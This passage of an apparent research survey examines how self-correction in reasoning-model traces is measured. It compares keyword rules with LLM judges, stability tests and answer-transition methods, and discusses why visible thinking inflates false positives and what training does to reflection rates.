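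Keyword rules can also miss reflection when the words they search for are suppressed. When the word-blocking method stopped Qwen3-32B from writing "wait" and the other listed words, the model still reflected. In one competition problem, it found that a root didn't satisfy the original equation and discarded it. A search for the blocked words would find no reflection. Blocking the words shortened QwQ-32B's traces on AIME 2025 by 31%, while accuracy changed from 66.67% to 68.00%. This suggests that either most of the lost reflections were unnecessary or the model made the necessary ones in other words. Instructing a model not to use certain words could cause the same error in a keyword rule, to the extent that the model obeys.

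### Four keywords against a judge

Yan and colleagues measured how well a keyword rule agrees with a judge model, Qwen3-32B. They split each trace into steps at blank lines and labelled a step reflective if it contained "wait", "let me check", "double-check" or "alternatively". They compared the two on 1,000 traces of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solving grade-school word problems. The judge read four steps at a time, with two earlier steps for context, and marked each step where a new reflection began.

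| | Judge: reflection starts | Judge: it does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keyword found** | 2,899 | 1,577 | 4,476 |
| **No keyword** | 2,018 | 21,919 | 23,937 |
| **Total** | 4,917 | 23,496 | 28,413 |

The keyword rule and the judge agreed on 87.3% of steps, but a rule that never flagged anything would have agreed with the judge on 82.7%. The judge also flagged 64.8% of the steps that the keyword rule flagged (precision), and the keyword rule caught 59.0% of the steps that the judge flagged (sensitivity).

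Keyword rules flagged 15.8% of steps as self-correction, close to the judge's 17.3%. The totals are close because the 1,577 steps that only the rules flagged nearly offset the 2,018 that only the judge flagged. These errors might not cancel on another model, so a similar total is weak evidence that a detector works.

Some of the disagreement arose because the judge marked only the first step of each reflection, while the rule flagged every step with a keyword. If a model wrote "Wait" and then "Let me check" in the next step of the same reflection, the second flag counted as a false positive. Yan and colleagues found this pattern when they inspected the disagreements. The rule also missed some reflections, including ones that began with unlisted phrases, such as "Hold on, is that right?", and rechecking with no verbal cue. The judge can also be wrong, and neither method was used to detect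 corrections.

The keyword labels were good enough for *ReflCtrl*, which averages a model's internal activations over reflective steps and over other steps, then uses the difference to make the model reflect more or less. When Yan and colleagues recomputed this difference with the judge's labels, it pointed in a similar direction (a mean cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means the same direction), and accuracy after steering differed by less than two percentage points. An average over thousands of steps can change little even when many labels are wrong, but each wrong label directly affects the count used to calculate a self-correction rate.

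### Conflict that never reaches the text

In *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) object to text cues in general. They argue that a model can be in internal conflict without writing anything that shows it, and that by the time hesitation appears in the text, the model may already be stuck in a loop. Their system, STARS, monitors the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally for each token. A sudden large change marks a possible turning point. If the change also reverses direction, STARS inserts a sentence that prompts the model to reconsider.

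Of 151 of these turning points examined by hand, 72.8% occurred while the model was doing something routine, such as starting a calculation. The other 27.2% showed signs of trouble, including hesitation and repeated reconsideration. So a sudden internal change is not itself a sign of error. The analysis also doesn't demonstrate conflict that the model left unstated, because the signs of trouble were in the surrounding text.

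Steering with STARS raised accuracy in most tests. On mathematics problems with unusual added conditions, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 48.08% to 54.62%. But the main comparisons don't test inserting the same sentences when a keyword appears, so they can't show that hidden states are a better signal than keywords. The objection also concerns conflicts that don't change the text, which aren't self-corrections.

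### When a keyword rule is enough

A keyword rule takes little compute, which matters most on large samples. An ordinary computer can search 40,000 responses quickly, while a judge would need at least one model call for each. The rule also flags the same responses every time, whereas a judge's verdicts may vary between runs, and the provider may withdraw the judge model.

A keyword rule is also easier to inspect than the reasons for a judge's verdict. Anyone who reads *SRPO*'s list can see that it counts "but" as hesitation and can discount the result. Judges are not necessarily more accurate, either. *Inherited, Not Invented* warns that automated judges can reverse trends found in human labels. That study compared 120 models and training checkpoints using word counts, which suited its purpose because it was tracing the word "wait" itself.

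For self-correction, a keyword rule is best used to find outputs for closer reading. This calls for a broader list than Liu and colleagues used, because a false positive only takes up some of the reader's time, while a correction that the rule misses is never read. The rule saves less reading when traces are long, since almost all of them may contain a match. In the invented table of 100 outputs from the first section, someone who read only the 42 flagged outputs would find 18 of the 20 corrections. Reading a random half of the other 58 would turn up, on average, one of the two that the rule missed.

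## Why visible thinking produces false positives

Reasoning models write out checks, doubts and half-formed plans. Most of this text corrects nothing, but it is full of the words that keyword rules search for. False positives have five main causes. Each invented example below contains a common marker but doesn't replace a wrong claim.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use of the word | "The passengers wait 12 minutes for the next train." |
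| Habitual opening phrase | "Wait, so now I add 340 and 68." |
| Confirmatory check | "Wait, is 17 × 4 really 68? Yes." |
| Tentative idea dropped | "Maybe I could use 17 × 25. Wait, splitting 24 is easier." |
| Quoted or restated text | "The student wrote 'I made a mistake', so I need to find it." |

The number of false positives from ordinary word use depends on the keyword list. For *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) compiled a list of markers to block, choosing words that often begin reflective sentences and are more frequent in reflective responses than in others. The list includes "Wait" and "Hmm", but also "I", "We", "Let", "Using" and "Case". A word can be more common in reflective text and still be common everywhere else, so this list would flag nearly every solution if someone used it as a detector. Longer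 phrases cause fewer false positives but still cause some, as when "check again" appeared in a plan to try the next value of k.

Ordinary uses of "wait" are probably rare in mathematics. *Inherited, Not Invented* found that about 89% of the "waits" in OLMo-3's solutions open a sentence, where the word is nearly always an interjection. Accepting "wait" only at the start of a sentence would therefore remove few false positives. Requiring the comma in "Wait," is riskier. The share of "waits" written that way fell from 88.9% to 37.5% during reinforcement learning, so this rule would miss most of the trained model's "waits", including any that began a real correction.

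Habitual openings are harder to filter out because the keyword appears in the right place and has the right meaning. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which only restates a whole number as a fraction. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) used GPT-5 to label the steps in mathematics traces from four reasoning models. Reflective steps often made up about a third or more of the total, and their frequency didn't reliably rise with the difficulty of the problem, as one would expect if much of the reflection were habit. However, *Understanding Aha Moments* found that human-sounding traits increased with difficulty, so the result may depend on what researchers count.

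The word "wait" still carries some information about whether there is an error. In one test, *Inherited, Not Invented* gave OLMo-3 the opening steps of a solution, either all correct or with one planted arithmetic error, and checked whether the model wrote "wait" within two sentences. After reinforcement learning, the model did so for 73.7% of the openings with an error and 25.4% of those without. The base model did so for 47.1% and 19.9%, respectively.

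But errors are usually much rarer than correct steps. If one opening in 20 contained an error, only about 13% of the trained model's "waits" would follow an error, compared with 11% for the base model. The trained model responds to many more errors than the base model, but it also says "wait" after so many more correct steps that the word is hardly better evidence of an error. And a "wait" that follows an error doesn't necessarily lead to a fix.

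Refining the keyword list won't remove the false positives caused by confirmatory checks, because these checks are real reflections. A model that writes "Wait, is 17 × 4 really 68?" may conclude "yes" or "no", and "Wait" appears before it has worked out which. The outcome is in the text that follows, which isn't part of the keyword match.

Models often drop ideas when they don't know how to approach a task. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* showed models a picture of a spiral with eight coloured dots and asked them to list the dots in order along the line. The models mostly followed the line when the spiral's turns were far apart, but when the turns were close together they tried other strategies, such as sorting the dots into rings or estimating their distance from the centre. In one trace, Kimi-K3 wrote, "Hmm green dot at lower-left may lie on outer circle?" The study counts the "hmm" as a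 self-correction, but the model was still guessing where the dot was. The researchers attribute much of the rise in "self-correction" on tighter spirals to these other strategies. If they are right, the rise may be largely guesses that the models tried and dropped.

Restated text is the easiest cause to deal with when the model copies the question word for word, because the evaluator can delete the copy before searching. Paraphrases are harder to find. Instructions can also cause false positives. When Yu and colleagues told two small reasoning models to avoid the words on their list, the counts for some frequent markers, such as "wait", rose on one benchmark. The researchers don't establish why, but the models may have repeated the instruction, including the forbidden words, while working out how to follow it.

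### Longer traces give a detector more chances to be wrong

*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reports how often reflection keywords appeared when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, answered 500 mathematics problems. Its outputs averaged 39.1 keywords in 1,547 words, or about one every 40 words. A plain keyword rule would flag almost all of these outputs.

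Suppose an evaluator adds a second stage that checks whether each match is a correction and wrongly accepts only 2% of matches. If its errors are independent, the chance that it rejects all 39 matches in an output with no correction is 0.98³⁹, or about 45%, so it would falsely flag about 55% of such outputs. To reduce that to 5%, it could wrongly accept only about one match in 760.

The real figure would probably be lower than 55%, because an output counts as only one false positive no matter how many errors it contains. Errors tend to cluster, since a confusing passage may contain several markers. The number of matches also varies, so errors would be concentrated in the outputs with the most matches.

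An evaluator can also reduce false positives by making fewer decisions per output. Elsewhere in the study, Zhuang and colleagues found 541 paragraphs with a keyword in the same model's traces for 100 other problems, or about five per problem. The gap between five and 39 is presumably due in part to paragraphs that contain several keywords, though the outputs may also have differed in length. With five decisions per output and the same 2% error rate, about 10% of outputs would be falsely flagged. Judging whole passages is therefore safer than judging each keyword, if the judge is no less accurate on passages.

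Larger models also write many markers. The table uses average counts from *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* for three models with readable traces and applies the same 2% error rate to each.

| Model | Markers, loose spiral | Markers, tight spiral | Falsely flagged, loose | Falsely flagged, tight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 9.25 | 19.49 | 17% | 33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 9.44 | 16.48 | 17% | 28% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 10.23 | 24.23 | 19% | 39% |

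A researcher who used this detector could conclude that Qwen3-VL-235B corrects itself twice as often on tight spirals as on loose ones, even if it never corrected itself. Much of the increase in markers comes from longer reasoning. Kimi-K3's markers rose by 75% between loose and tight spirals while its reasoning grew by 81%, so its markers per 1,000 tokens fell slightly, from 3.7 to 3.6. Qwen3-VL-235B's rate rose from 15.6 to 18.5, a much smaller increase than in its raw count.

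Traces of equal length can also contain very different numbers of "waits". On 500 mathematics problems, *Inherited, Not Invented* measured 4.23 per 1,000 tokens for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, 2.83 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.91 for the newer Qwen3.8-27B. The rate also depends on sampling temperature. The final version of OLMo-3 trained with reinforcement learning alone produced about 12 "waits" per 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 at 0.6. An evaluator who changes the temperature between two runs could mistake the different rate for a change in behaviour.

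*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) addresses part of the problem by counting markers per 1,000 characters. It also separates hedges such as "wait" and "hmm" from explicit phrases such as "scratch that" and "ignore that". The list of explicit phrases should produce fewer false positives, but dividing by length doesn't remove any. If 90% of the matches are false before the division, 90% are still false after it.

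### Does a real reflection have to happen twice?

Zhuang and colleagues argue that most keyword matches don't indicate genuine reflection or changes of approach. They needed examples of a model reflecting so they could steer its reasoning by adjusting its internal activations, as *ReflCtrl* does. They built on SEAL, which searches each paragraph for words such as "wait", "verify" and "alternatively" to find reflection and changes of approach. They merged these two behaviours into one category.

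They tested the 541 paragraphs this search found. For each, they cut the trace just before the paragraph and had the model continue from there ten times, writing at most 128 tokens each time at a temperature of 0.7. The paragraph's stability score is the share of continuations in which the behaviour reappeared.

The mean score, which the paper treats as the average probability of triggering the behaviour, was 0.167. In 292 cases (54%), the behaviour never reappeared. Only 36 paragraphs (6.7%) reached the threshold of 0.8, and the other 93.3% counted as unstable. Zhuang and colleagues interpret this as many coincidental matches and a few genuine ones.

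Selecting paragraphs by stability score improved steering. With outputs limited to 1,024 tokens, accuracy was 42.6% when steering used all 541 paragraphs and 49.6% when it used only the 36 stable ones. Five random selections of 36 paragraphs averaged 42.5%, so the improvement didn't come from using fewer examples. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations was also more confident that the stable paragraphs were reflections or changes of approach. The stability score therefore picks out places where the model's internal state is more distinctive.

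A language model's output is partly random, so a model can correct itself in one run without doing so in most others. For example, if it corrects the slip in the trace that begins "17 × 4 = 58, total 398" in two runs out of ten, the score is 0.2 and the paragraph counts as unstable. But the two runs where the model replaced 58 with 68 still contain real corrections, so it doesn't follow that 93.3% of the matches were false positives.

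In an extreme case, a model might have a 5% chance of starting a real reflection at each of 100 paragraph breaks in a trace. It would reflect about five times. If an experimenter generated new continuations from those same places, each reflection would recur in only about 5% of them, and about 60% of the reflections wouldn't recur in any of ten attempts. This imaginary model would look less stable than the one in the study, even though its keyword matches contained no false positives.

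A high score can also mislead. If a model writes "Wait, let me check" before every final answer, the phrase will reappear in all ten continuations and the paragraph will score 1.0, even if the model never finds an error. A stability filter would therefore keep this habitual phrase, which a count of corrections should exclude.

Some details of the test also make the scores hard to interpret. The study seems to use keywords again to decide whether the behaviour recurred, so a silent correction would count as a failure and a coincidental "wait" as a success. A correction that began after 128 tokens wouldn't count either. With only ten continuations, a paragraph with a true recurrence rate of exactly 80% would miss the threshold about 32% of the time. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that ten samples are coarse, but argue they are enough to tell a rate near zero from one above 80%. That seems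 right, and noise alone doesn't explain the skew in the scores. If every paragraph had a recurrence rate of 16.7%, only about 16% would have scored zero, but 54% did.

The study therefore shows that a keyword is a poor guide to where this model will reflect predictably. To find the false positive rate, people would have to read the 541 paragraphs and decide whether and how each one changed the earlier claims. A paragraph that replaced 58 with 68 would count as a correction regardless of its score.

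### Raw traces and summaries

*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* searched the full traces of GLM-4.6V, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3-VL-235B, but only summaries for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, whose providers don't show the full reasoning. On tight spirals, the full traces averaged between 16 and 24 markers for each model. The summaries averaged 1.45 for GPT-5.4, 1.66 for Gemini 3 Flash and 6.38 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

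GPT-5.4 may reconsider more often than its reasoning summary shows. It used 3,443 reasoning tokens on average for these spirals, more than twice as many as Qwen3-VL-235B, and that total probably includes reasoning left out of the summary. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many markers the missing text contained. The researchers similarly suspect that Gemini's figure in a different word count is low because its summary is so limited. The keyword lists also differed between models.

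GPT-5.4 also benefited by far the most from reasoning. Its accuracy on tight spirals was 55.5 percentage points higher with reasoning switched on, while Qwen3-VL-235B, which had the most markers, didn't improve substantially. GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning could have contained many useful corrections or needed few, but we can't tell which from the marker counts.

Summaries can also produce false positives. The keywords for Gemini 3 Flash's bold headings include "correct", so a heading such as "Confirming the Correct Order" would match even though it describes a confirmatory check. Someone would have to read the heading to exclude it.

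A judge can't fully solve this problem, because a summary often leaves out the details needed to verify a correction. "I rechecked the product and fixed the total" reports a correction but gives neither the old total nor the new one, so nobody can check that the first was wrong and the second right. A judge that accepts such reports measures how often summaries mention corrections rather than how often the model makes them.

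### When reasoning continues into the answer

Even when the full output is available, the boundary between trace and answer isn't always reliable. Early-exit methods save computing time by stopping a model's reasoning once it seems to have settled on an answer, sometimes by inserting the tag that normally closes the trace. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that models sometimes keep reasoning after the inserted tag and later write a second closing tag.

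Models varied a lot in how often they wrote a second closing tag. With DEER, an early-exit method, QwQ-32B did so in 33.9% of outputs, averaged over five benchmarks. The rate was 16.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and less than 3% for two other models. No model wrote a second tag after closing its trace by itself. The more reasoning DEER had cut off, the more likely the model was to continue.

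The text between the two tags looks like a reasoning trace. On AIME problems with DEER, the affected QwQ-32B outputs had a median of 17 "waits" before the second tag and none after it. In all, 513 of QwQ-32B's 2,087 answers (about 25%) contained "Wait". An evaluator who treated everything after the first closing tag as the answer would unknowingly search a lot of reasoning.

Splitting the output at the last closing tag fixes most of these cases, because 387 of the 513 answers contained a second tag. Of the other 126, about 6% of all answers, 90 ended without a second tag and 36 ran until they reached the length limit, so no later tag marks where the reasoning stopped.

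Some of these "waits" may contain real corrections. Koh and colleagues made the 14-billion-parameter model stop more reliably by increasing its attention to the inserted tag. On the 99 problems from one mathematics benchmark where it had previously continued, this reduced its accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%. They think the extra reasoning had partly made up for what the early exit removed. An evaluator who deletes everything before the second tag would therefore lose any such corrections.

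### Does scoring only the answer solve the problem?

Scoring only the final answer would bring the false positive rate close to zero, because a normal answer contains few markers. For a reasoning model, it would also bring sensitivity close to zero, because most corrections appear only in the trace. If the trace contains "17 × 4 = 58, total 398. Wait, 17 × 4 = 68, so 408", the answer may be just "17 × 24 = 408". A judge that sees only this answer can't tell whether the model fixed an error or never made one.

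Some false positives would remain. An answer about trains can contain "wait", and a model explaining a student's error can quote "I made a mistake".

An answer can also describe a correction that the evaluator can't check. Yu and colleagues print one response, generated with the listed markers blocked, in which the model writes that "the initial answer given by the assistant was 170", calls it incorrect and gives 350 instead. A judge would need the earlier text to tell whether the model had ever given 170 as its answer.

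The opposite case is a correction between the trace and the answer. If the trace ends at 398 and the answer gives 408, the model has replaced a wrong total with the right one, perhaps without mentioning it. A search of either one alone would miss the correction, so finding it requires comparing the two.

Scoring only the answer makes sense when an evaluator wants to measure what users see, such as whether a chatbot openly withdraws a wrong statement. To estimate how often a reasoning model corrects itself, a judge needs both the trace and the answer, with the boundary between them marked. The evaluator can then record where each correction happened and whether the answer used it. If a model shows only a summary of its reasoning, the evaluator can report only how many corrections the summary mentions.

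## Telling a correction from a check that confirms

A marker shows at most where a reflection begins. To tell a correction from a check that confirms the earlier claim, a researcher has to compare the model's claims before and after the reflection. On problems with one short answer, the answer is the easiest claim to compare, because reasoning models often output an answer several times before they stop.

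### Comparing each answer with the next

The method has three steps. A language model lists every candidate answer in the trace, in order. A program checks each candidate against the answer key. The researcher then compares each candidate with the one after it. Take this invented trace for 17 × 24:

1. 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58.
2. So 17 × 24 = 398.
3. Wait, 17 × 4 = 68, so the total is 408.
4. The last digit should be 8, because 7 × 4 = 28. Good.
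5. The answer is 408.

The three candidates are 398 in line 2 and 408 in lines 3 and 5. The answer goes from wrong to right between lines 2 and 3, so that pair contains a correction. It stays right between lines 3 and 5, so the text between them only confirms it. The result would be the same without the word "wait" or with a better check in line 4. The current check is poor because 398 also ends in 8.

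Two neighbouring candidates can form five kinds of transition. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) classes two as confirmatory and one as corrective.

| Transition | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 408, then 408 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong to same wrong | 398, then 398 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong to right | 398, then 408 | Corrective |
| Wrong to other wrong | 398, then 418 | Neither |
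| Right to wrong | 408, then 398 | Neither |

The rule does well on the four traces that the keyword lists failed on. It finds a correction in (a), a confirmation in (b) and a harmful revision in (d). It finds nothing in (c), the silent correction, because that trace replaces 58 with 68 before it states any total, so 408 is its only candidate.

### What eight models did after their first answer

Kang and colleagues tested eight reasoning models with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote 3,427 outputs on five mathematics benchmarks: 32 for each of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, four for each of 83 problems from the easier AMC competition, and one for each of 675 problems from Olympiad Bench and 500 from MATH500.

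Another model, gpt-oss-120b, extracted the candidates. It was prompted to find lines that give an answer to the problem, or a value one trivial step away from an answer, and not to judge whether they were right. For example, if the answer is the remainder after division by 1,000 and a line gives N = 123456, the extractor records 456. This is easier than judging corrections directly, because the extractor doesn't need to be able to solve the problem.

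Over 90% of the transitions were confirmatory for every model and benchmark. Transitions from wrong to right made up less than 2% in most cases. The paper shows the exact share for each model only in charts.

Four people checked 426 candidates from 100 randomly chosen outputs. They agreed with the extractor on 94.1% of the lines and found 94.0% of the recorded answers in a usable form. Kang and colleagues also tried extractors that combined either of two models with either of two prompts, and the first candidate tended to appear equally far into the trace with all four combinations.

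These checks leave some doubt about the rarest transitions. The reviewers saw only lines the extractor picked out, so they couldn't count the candidates it missed. An error rate of 6% is also large compared with a corrective share of 2%. If the extractor records a right answer in the wrong form, the program may mark it wrong, and the next mention of the same answer will then look like a correction.

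This may have happened. On AIME 2024, where every answer is a whole number, the change in accuracy from first to final answers ranged from a 1.2-point drop to a 2.1-point gain, depending on the model. On Olympiad Bench, where answers can be longer expressions, accuracy rose by 3.4 to 8.6 points. The models may have corrected more errors on Olympiad Bench, but extraction mistakes would produce the same pattern.

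The confirmatory share has a different problem, because the prompt required the extractor to record every restatement of an answer, even one already recorded. Two lines in a row that both give 408 therefore count as a confirmatory reflection, although the model checked nothing between them. In the invented trace, one of two transitions is corrective. If the model repeated "the answer is 408" three more times, the corrective share would fall to one in five even though its reasoning had not changed. The 90% is a share of pairs of consecutive stated answers, and the share of actual checks that confirm could be lower.

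### A small share of reflections can repair most wrong answers

A model's correction rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per wrong first answer or per reflection. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B's first candidate was right on 461 of the 500 problems (92.2%) and its final answer on 487 (97.4%). It therefore repaired at least 26 of its 39 wrong first answers, or two-thirds, and more if it also spoiled some right ones. But it stated about seven candidates per problem, which makes nearly 3,000 reflections (transitions from one candidate to the next), and 26 is only 0.9% of those.

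Extraction errors may have inflated the second figure, which also varies greatly with problem difficulty. On AIME 2024, the same model's accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 82.1%, which means it corrected a net total of about 2% of its wrong first answers.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether examples of correction teach a model to correct itself. They fine-tuned two smaller models on five sets of traces that covered the same problems. In one set every trace contained a wrong-to-right transition, in another none did, and the other three were mixtures. They measured how often the fine-tuned models followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one. The rate was between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. There was no sign that more corrective examples helped.

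Reinforcement learning also had little effect on how much reflection after the first answer improved accuracy. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points and the gain from later reflection by 0.1. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. A first answer can already be the product of several corrections, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem against the claim that reinforcement learning teaches models to correct themselves.

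### Corrections that leave no changed answer

According to the average token counts that Kang and colleagues report, between 59% and 85% of a trace comes before the first candidate answer, depending on the model. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B averaged 10,723 tokens before its first candidate and 3,676 after it. An error made and fixed before the first candidate doesn't show up as a changed answer. A rise in first-answer accuracy could therefore mean that a model makes fewer errors or that it repairs more of them before giving that answer.

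The method can also miss corrections later in the trace. A model might reach 408 by faulty reasoning, then correct the reasoning and reach 408 again. The method counts this as right to right, although the model replaced a wrong claim with a right one. Essays, plans and most other open-ended work also have no short answer to extract.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* avoids some of these problems by also judging checks of intermediate results. The study took traces from Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on four mathematics benchmarks and split them into steps at line breaks. GPT-5 then judged the steps in two stages.

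In the first stage, GPT-5 decided whether a step was a reflection. The prompt was strict: the step had to refer explicitly to the model's own reasoning and monitor, evaluate or revise it, in words such as "I should check". A step that mainly calculated something never qualified. In the second stage, GPT-5 saw each reflective step with the text around it and chose one of four labels:

- a successful repair
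- an unsuccessful repair
- exploration of a strategy
- unable to classify

A repair was successful only if the earlier result was wrong, the step exposed the error, and the model replaced the wrong result with the right one without introducing a new error. This is close to the earlier definition of a self-correction, but it also requires the model to notice the error.

Roughly 40% to 58% of Qwen3-8B's reflections checked earlier results, and most of the rest explored strategies. The paper calls about 85% to 95% of the checks confirmatory, meaning they were labeled "unsuccessful." But under the prompt, a check also gets that label if it misses a real error or introduces a new one. Trace (d), in which the model rechecks 408 and replaces it with 398, would therefore count as confirmatory. The other 5% to 15% of checks are still a fair measure of successful corrections.

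A human expert labelled 1,000 of the reflective steps independently. The paper gives the full comparison:

| Human label | GPT-5: corrective | GPT-5: confirmatory | GPT-5: strategy | GPT-5: unable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Corrective** | 47 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 54 |
| **Confirmatory** | 1 | 369 | 17 | 41 | 428 |
| **Strategy** | 0 | 4 | 471 | 43 | 518 |
| **Total** | 48 | 374 | 489 | 89 | 1,000 |

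GPT-5 and the expert agreed on 88.7% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) The result is even better for corrections. GPT-5 found 47 of the 54 corrections the expert identified, a sensitivity of 87%, and only one of the 48 it reported was false. Most of the disagreements were steps that GPT-5 declined to classify.

However, the expert saw only steps that GPT-5 had already accepted as reflections. A silent correction like (c) fails the first stage because it contains no remark about the model's own reasoning, so it could not appear in the table. The 87% is therefore the sensitivity of the second stage alone. The sensitivity of the whole procedure must be lower if the models make any silent corrections.

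To build a tool that suppresses unnecessary checks, the researchers in the same paper also collected 10,000 checks from older competition problems and had GPT-5 label them. About 30% were necessary, meaning that they identified an error or corrected a result. That is at least twice the share in the main analysis. The problems and prompts were different, and the researchers discarded checks that GPT-5 couldn't label, but the paper doesn't explain the gap.

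### Shallow checks and silent agreement

Checks that confirm earlier reasoning can be as hard to detect as corrections when the model doesn't announce them. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* searched a 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces on 500 mathematics problems for reflections that affirm what came before. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, acting as the judge, first decided whether each step was a reflection, with help from an earlier detection method, and then whether the reflection affirmed the preceding reasoning.

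The judge agreed with human labels 80.6% of the time on 20 problems. Many affirmations contain a phrase such as "that's correct", but some just repeat the earlier conclusion, and the researchers say these cause most of the difficulty. If a model writes "17 × 4 = 68" twice, the second line could be a check, or the model could just be restating a number it needs. The 80.6% figure doesn't show whether the judge's errors fell mainly on affirmations or on other reflections, so we can't tell from it how accurate a count of the other reflections would be.

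Chen and colleagues found that the checks models make after reaching an answer are mostly shallow. They divide reflection into four kinds: reviewing earlier work for errors, asking what would have happened under other conditions, finding the cause of a failure, and adjusting the strategy. The checks after an answer were mostly reviews of earlier work and seldom led to a substantive revision.

Their evidence is strongest for this common kind of reflection. People labelled 9,841 steps, and Gemini-2.5-Flash labelled another 267,693 using a prompt the researchers had improved by repeatedly comparing its labels with experts' labels. Kappa was 0.811 over all steps but 0.594 when each category had equal weight, because agreement was poor on rare categories, including finding the cause of an error. A judge that often misses deeper reflection would make reflection look shallower than it is.

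The experimenters also took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct itself and prompted it to reflect more fully. The models then fixed 43 (69%) of these errors, which their own checks had missed. These fixes aren't self-corrections, because the experimenters prompted them, and a plain second attempt might have fixed some of the errors too.

### Is a check that confirms wasted?

The rarity of corrections doesn't show that the other checks were pointless, because the outcome of a check is unknown until the model does it. If one check in ten exposes an error that would have made the answer wrong and the other nine confirm the work, dropping all ten would still lower accuracy.

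Kang and colleagues tested the effect of removing checks by stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer. The model used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. They then trained a small classifier to predict from the question alone whether reflection was likely to fix an answer, and let the model continue to its third candidate when it was. This reduced the accuracy loss to 2.9 points, and the model still used 24.5% fewer tokens.

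*Self-Verification Dilemma* reports a smaller drop in accuracy from a milder intervention. Whenever a model began a check, the researchers inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. Doing this for every check lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points in three models. When they did it only where similar earlier checks had nearly always been unnecessary, accuracy rose by about half a point in two models and fell by 0.9 points in the third. The inserted sentence also implies that the result is correct, so when the result is wrong, the experiment adds a false assurance as well as removing a check.

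Removing most confirmatory checks would probably do little harm, provided that something can identify the ones to keep. A confirmatory check can also give a reader some reason to trust the answer, but only if the check could have failed. Multiplying 17 by 4 again would have exposed the error behind 398, but the last-digit check in the invented trace would have missed it.

### Why training can spread a behaviour that predicts little

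In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) studied the separate question of whether traces that contain a self-correction are more likely to end in a right answer. They used 15,282 traces from 15 open models on six benchmarks, three of text problems and three that also involve images. The main models had 3 to 9 billion parameters. Some were reasoning models, and most of the others were ordinary versions from the same families.

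GPT-4o labelled each trace for nine behaviours. It received the question, the correct answer and the full output, and marked self-correction as present if the model explicitly revised or corrected an earlier statement. This measures revisions, so it includes (d) and probably excludes (c).

The researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with those of three other judges on 600 mathematics traces. For self-correction, kappa ranged from 0.53 to 0.82 depending on the judge. They also checked 120 traces by hand for six behaviours and agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1% of the 720 decisions.

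They measured the value of each behaviour b by its Behavioral Lift:

Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

On the text benchmarks, 71.3% of traces with a self-correction reached the right answer, compared with 58.9% of those without, a lift of 12.4 points. On the image benchmarks, the lift was 20.1 points. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21% to 55% of the reasoning models' traces, depending on the benchmark, and in 3% to 15% of the comparison models' traces. Longer traces explain part of this difference but not all of it. Yet six of the nine behaviours had a higher lift than self-correction on the text benchmarks, and training had left those six largely unchanged.

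The highest of these figures need caution. "Confidence calibration", meaning the model sounds as sure as its reasoning justifies, had a lift of 79.6 points on text. GPT-4o was shown the correct answer and gave this label to only 0.6% of wrong traces, so it may partly have been labelling correctness itself. Nyandwi and colleagues reply that the label was also rare on lucky guesses, where the answer is right and the reasoning isn't. That weakens the objection, but GPT-4o also judged which answers were lucky guesses.

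Self-correction has a low lift partly because it requires an error. Suppose a model writes 200 traces with these results:

| Trace | Number | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 120 | 120 |
| Error, corrected | 40 | 30 |
| Error, not corrected | 40 | 8 |

Traces with a correction are right 75% of the time. Traces without one are right 80% of the time (128 of 160), because most of them contain no error, so the lift is −5 points. Among traces that do contain an error, though, accuracy is 75% with a correction and 20% without one.

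The real data show a similar pattern. Among 4,778 traces in which GPT-4o detected at least one failure, those with a self-correction were 39 points more likely to end in a right answer. But the list of failures includes lucky guesses, which end in a right answer by definition. On MATH500, 7.9% of the reasoning models' traces were lucky guesses. By a rough calculation from the published rates, only about 12% of their traces contained a failure and still ended in a right answer. Many apparent recoveries may therefore not involve any repair.

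Training can make self-correction common without selecting for the corrections that help. A reward for the final answer applies to the whole trace, so a useless revision is rewarded as much as a vital one if the answer is right. Imitation may also make self-correction more common. Before any reinforcement learning, when OLMo-3 models had learned only from example outputs, self-correction appeared in 34.5% of the reasoning version's traces and 1.0% of the ordinary version's.

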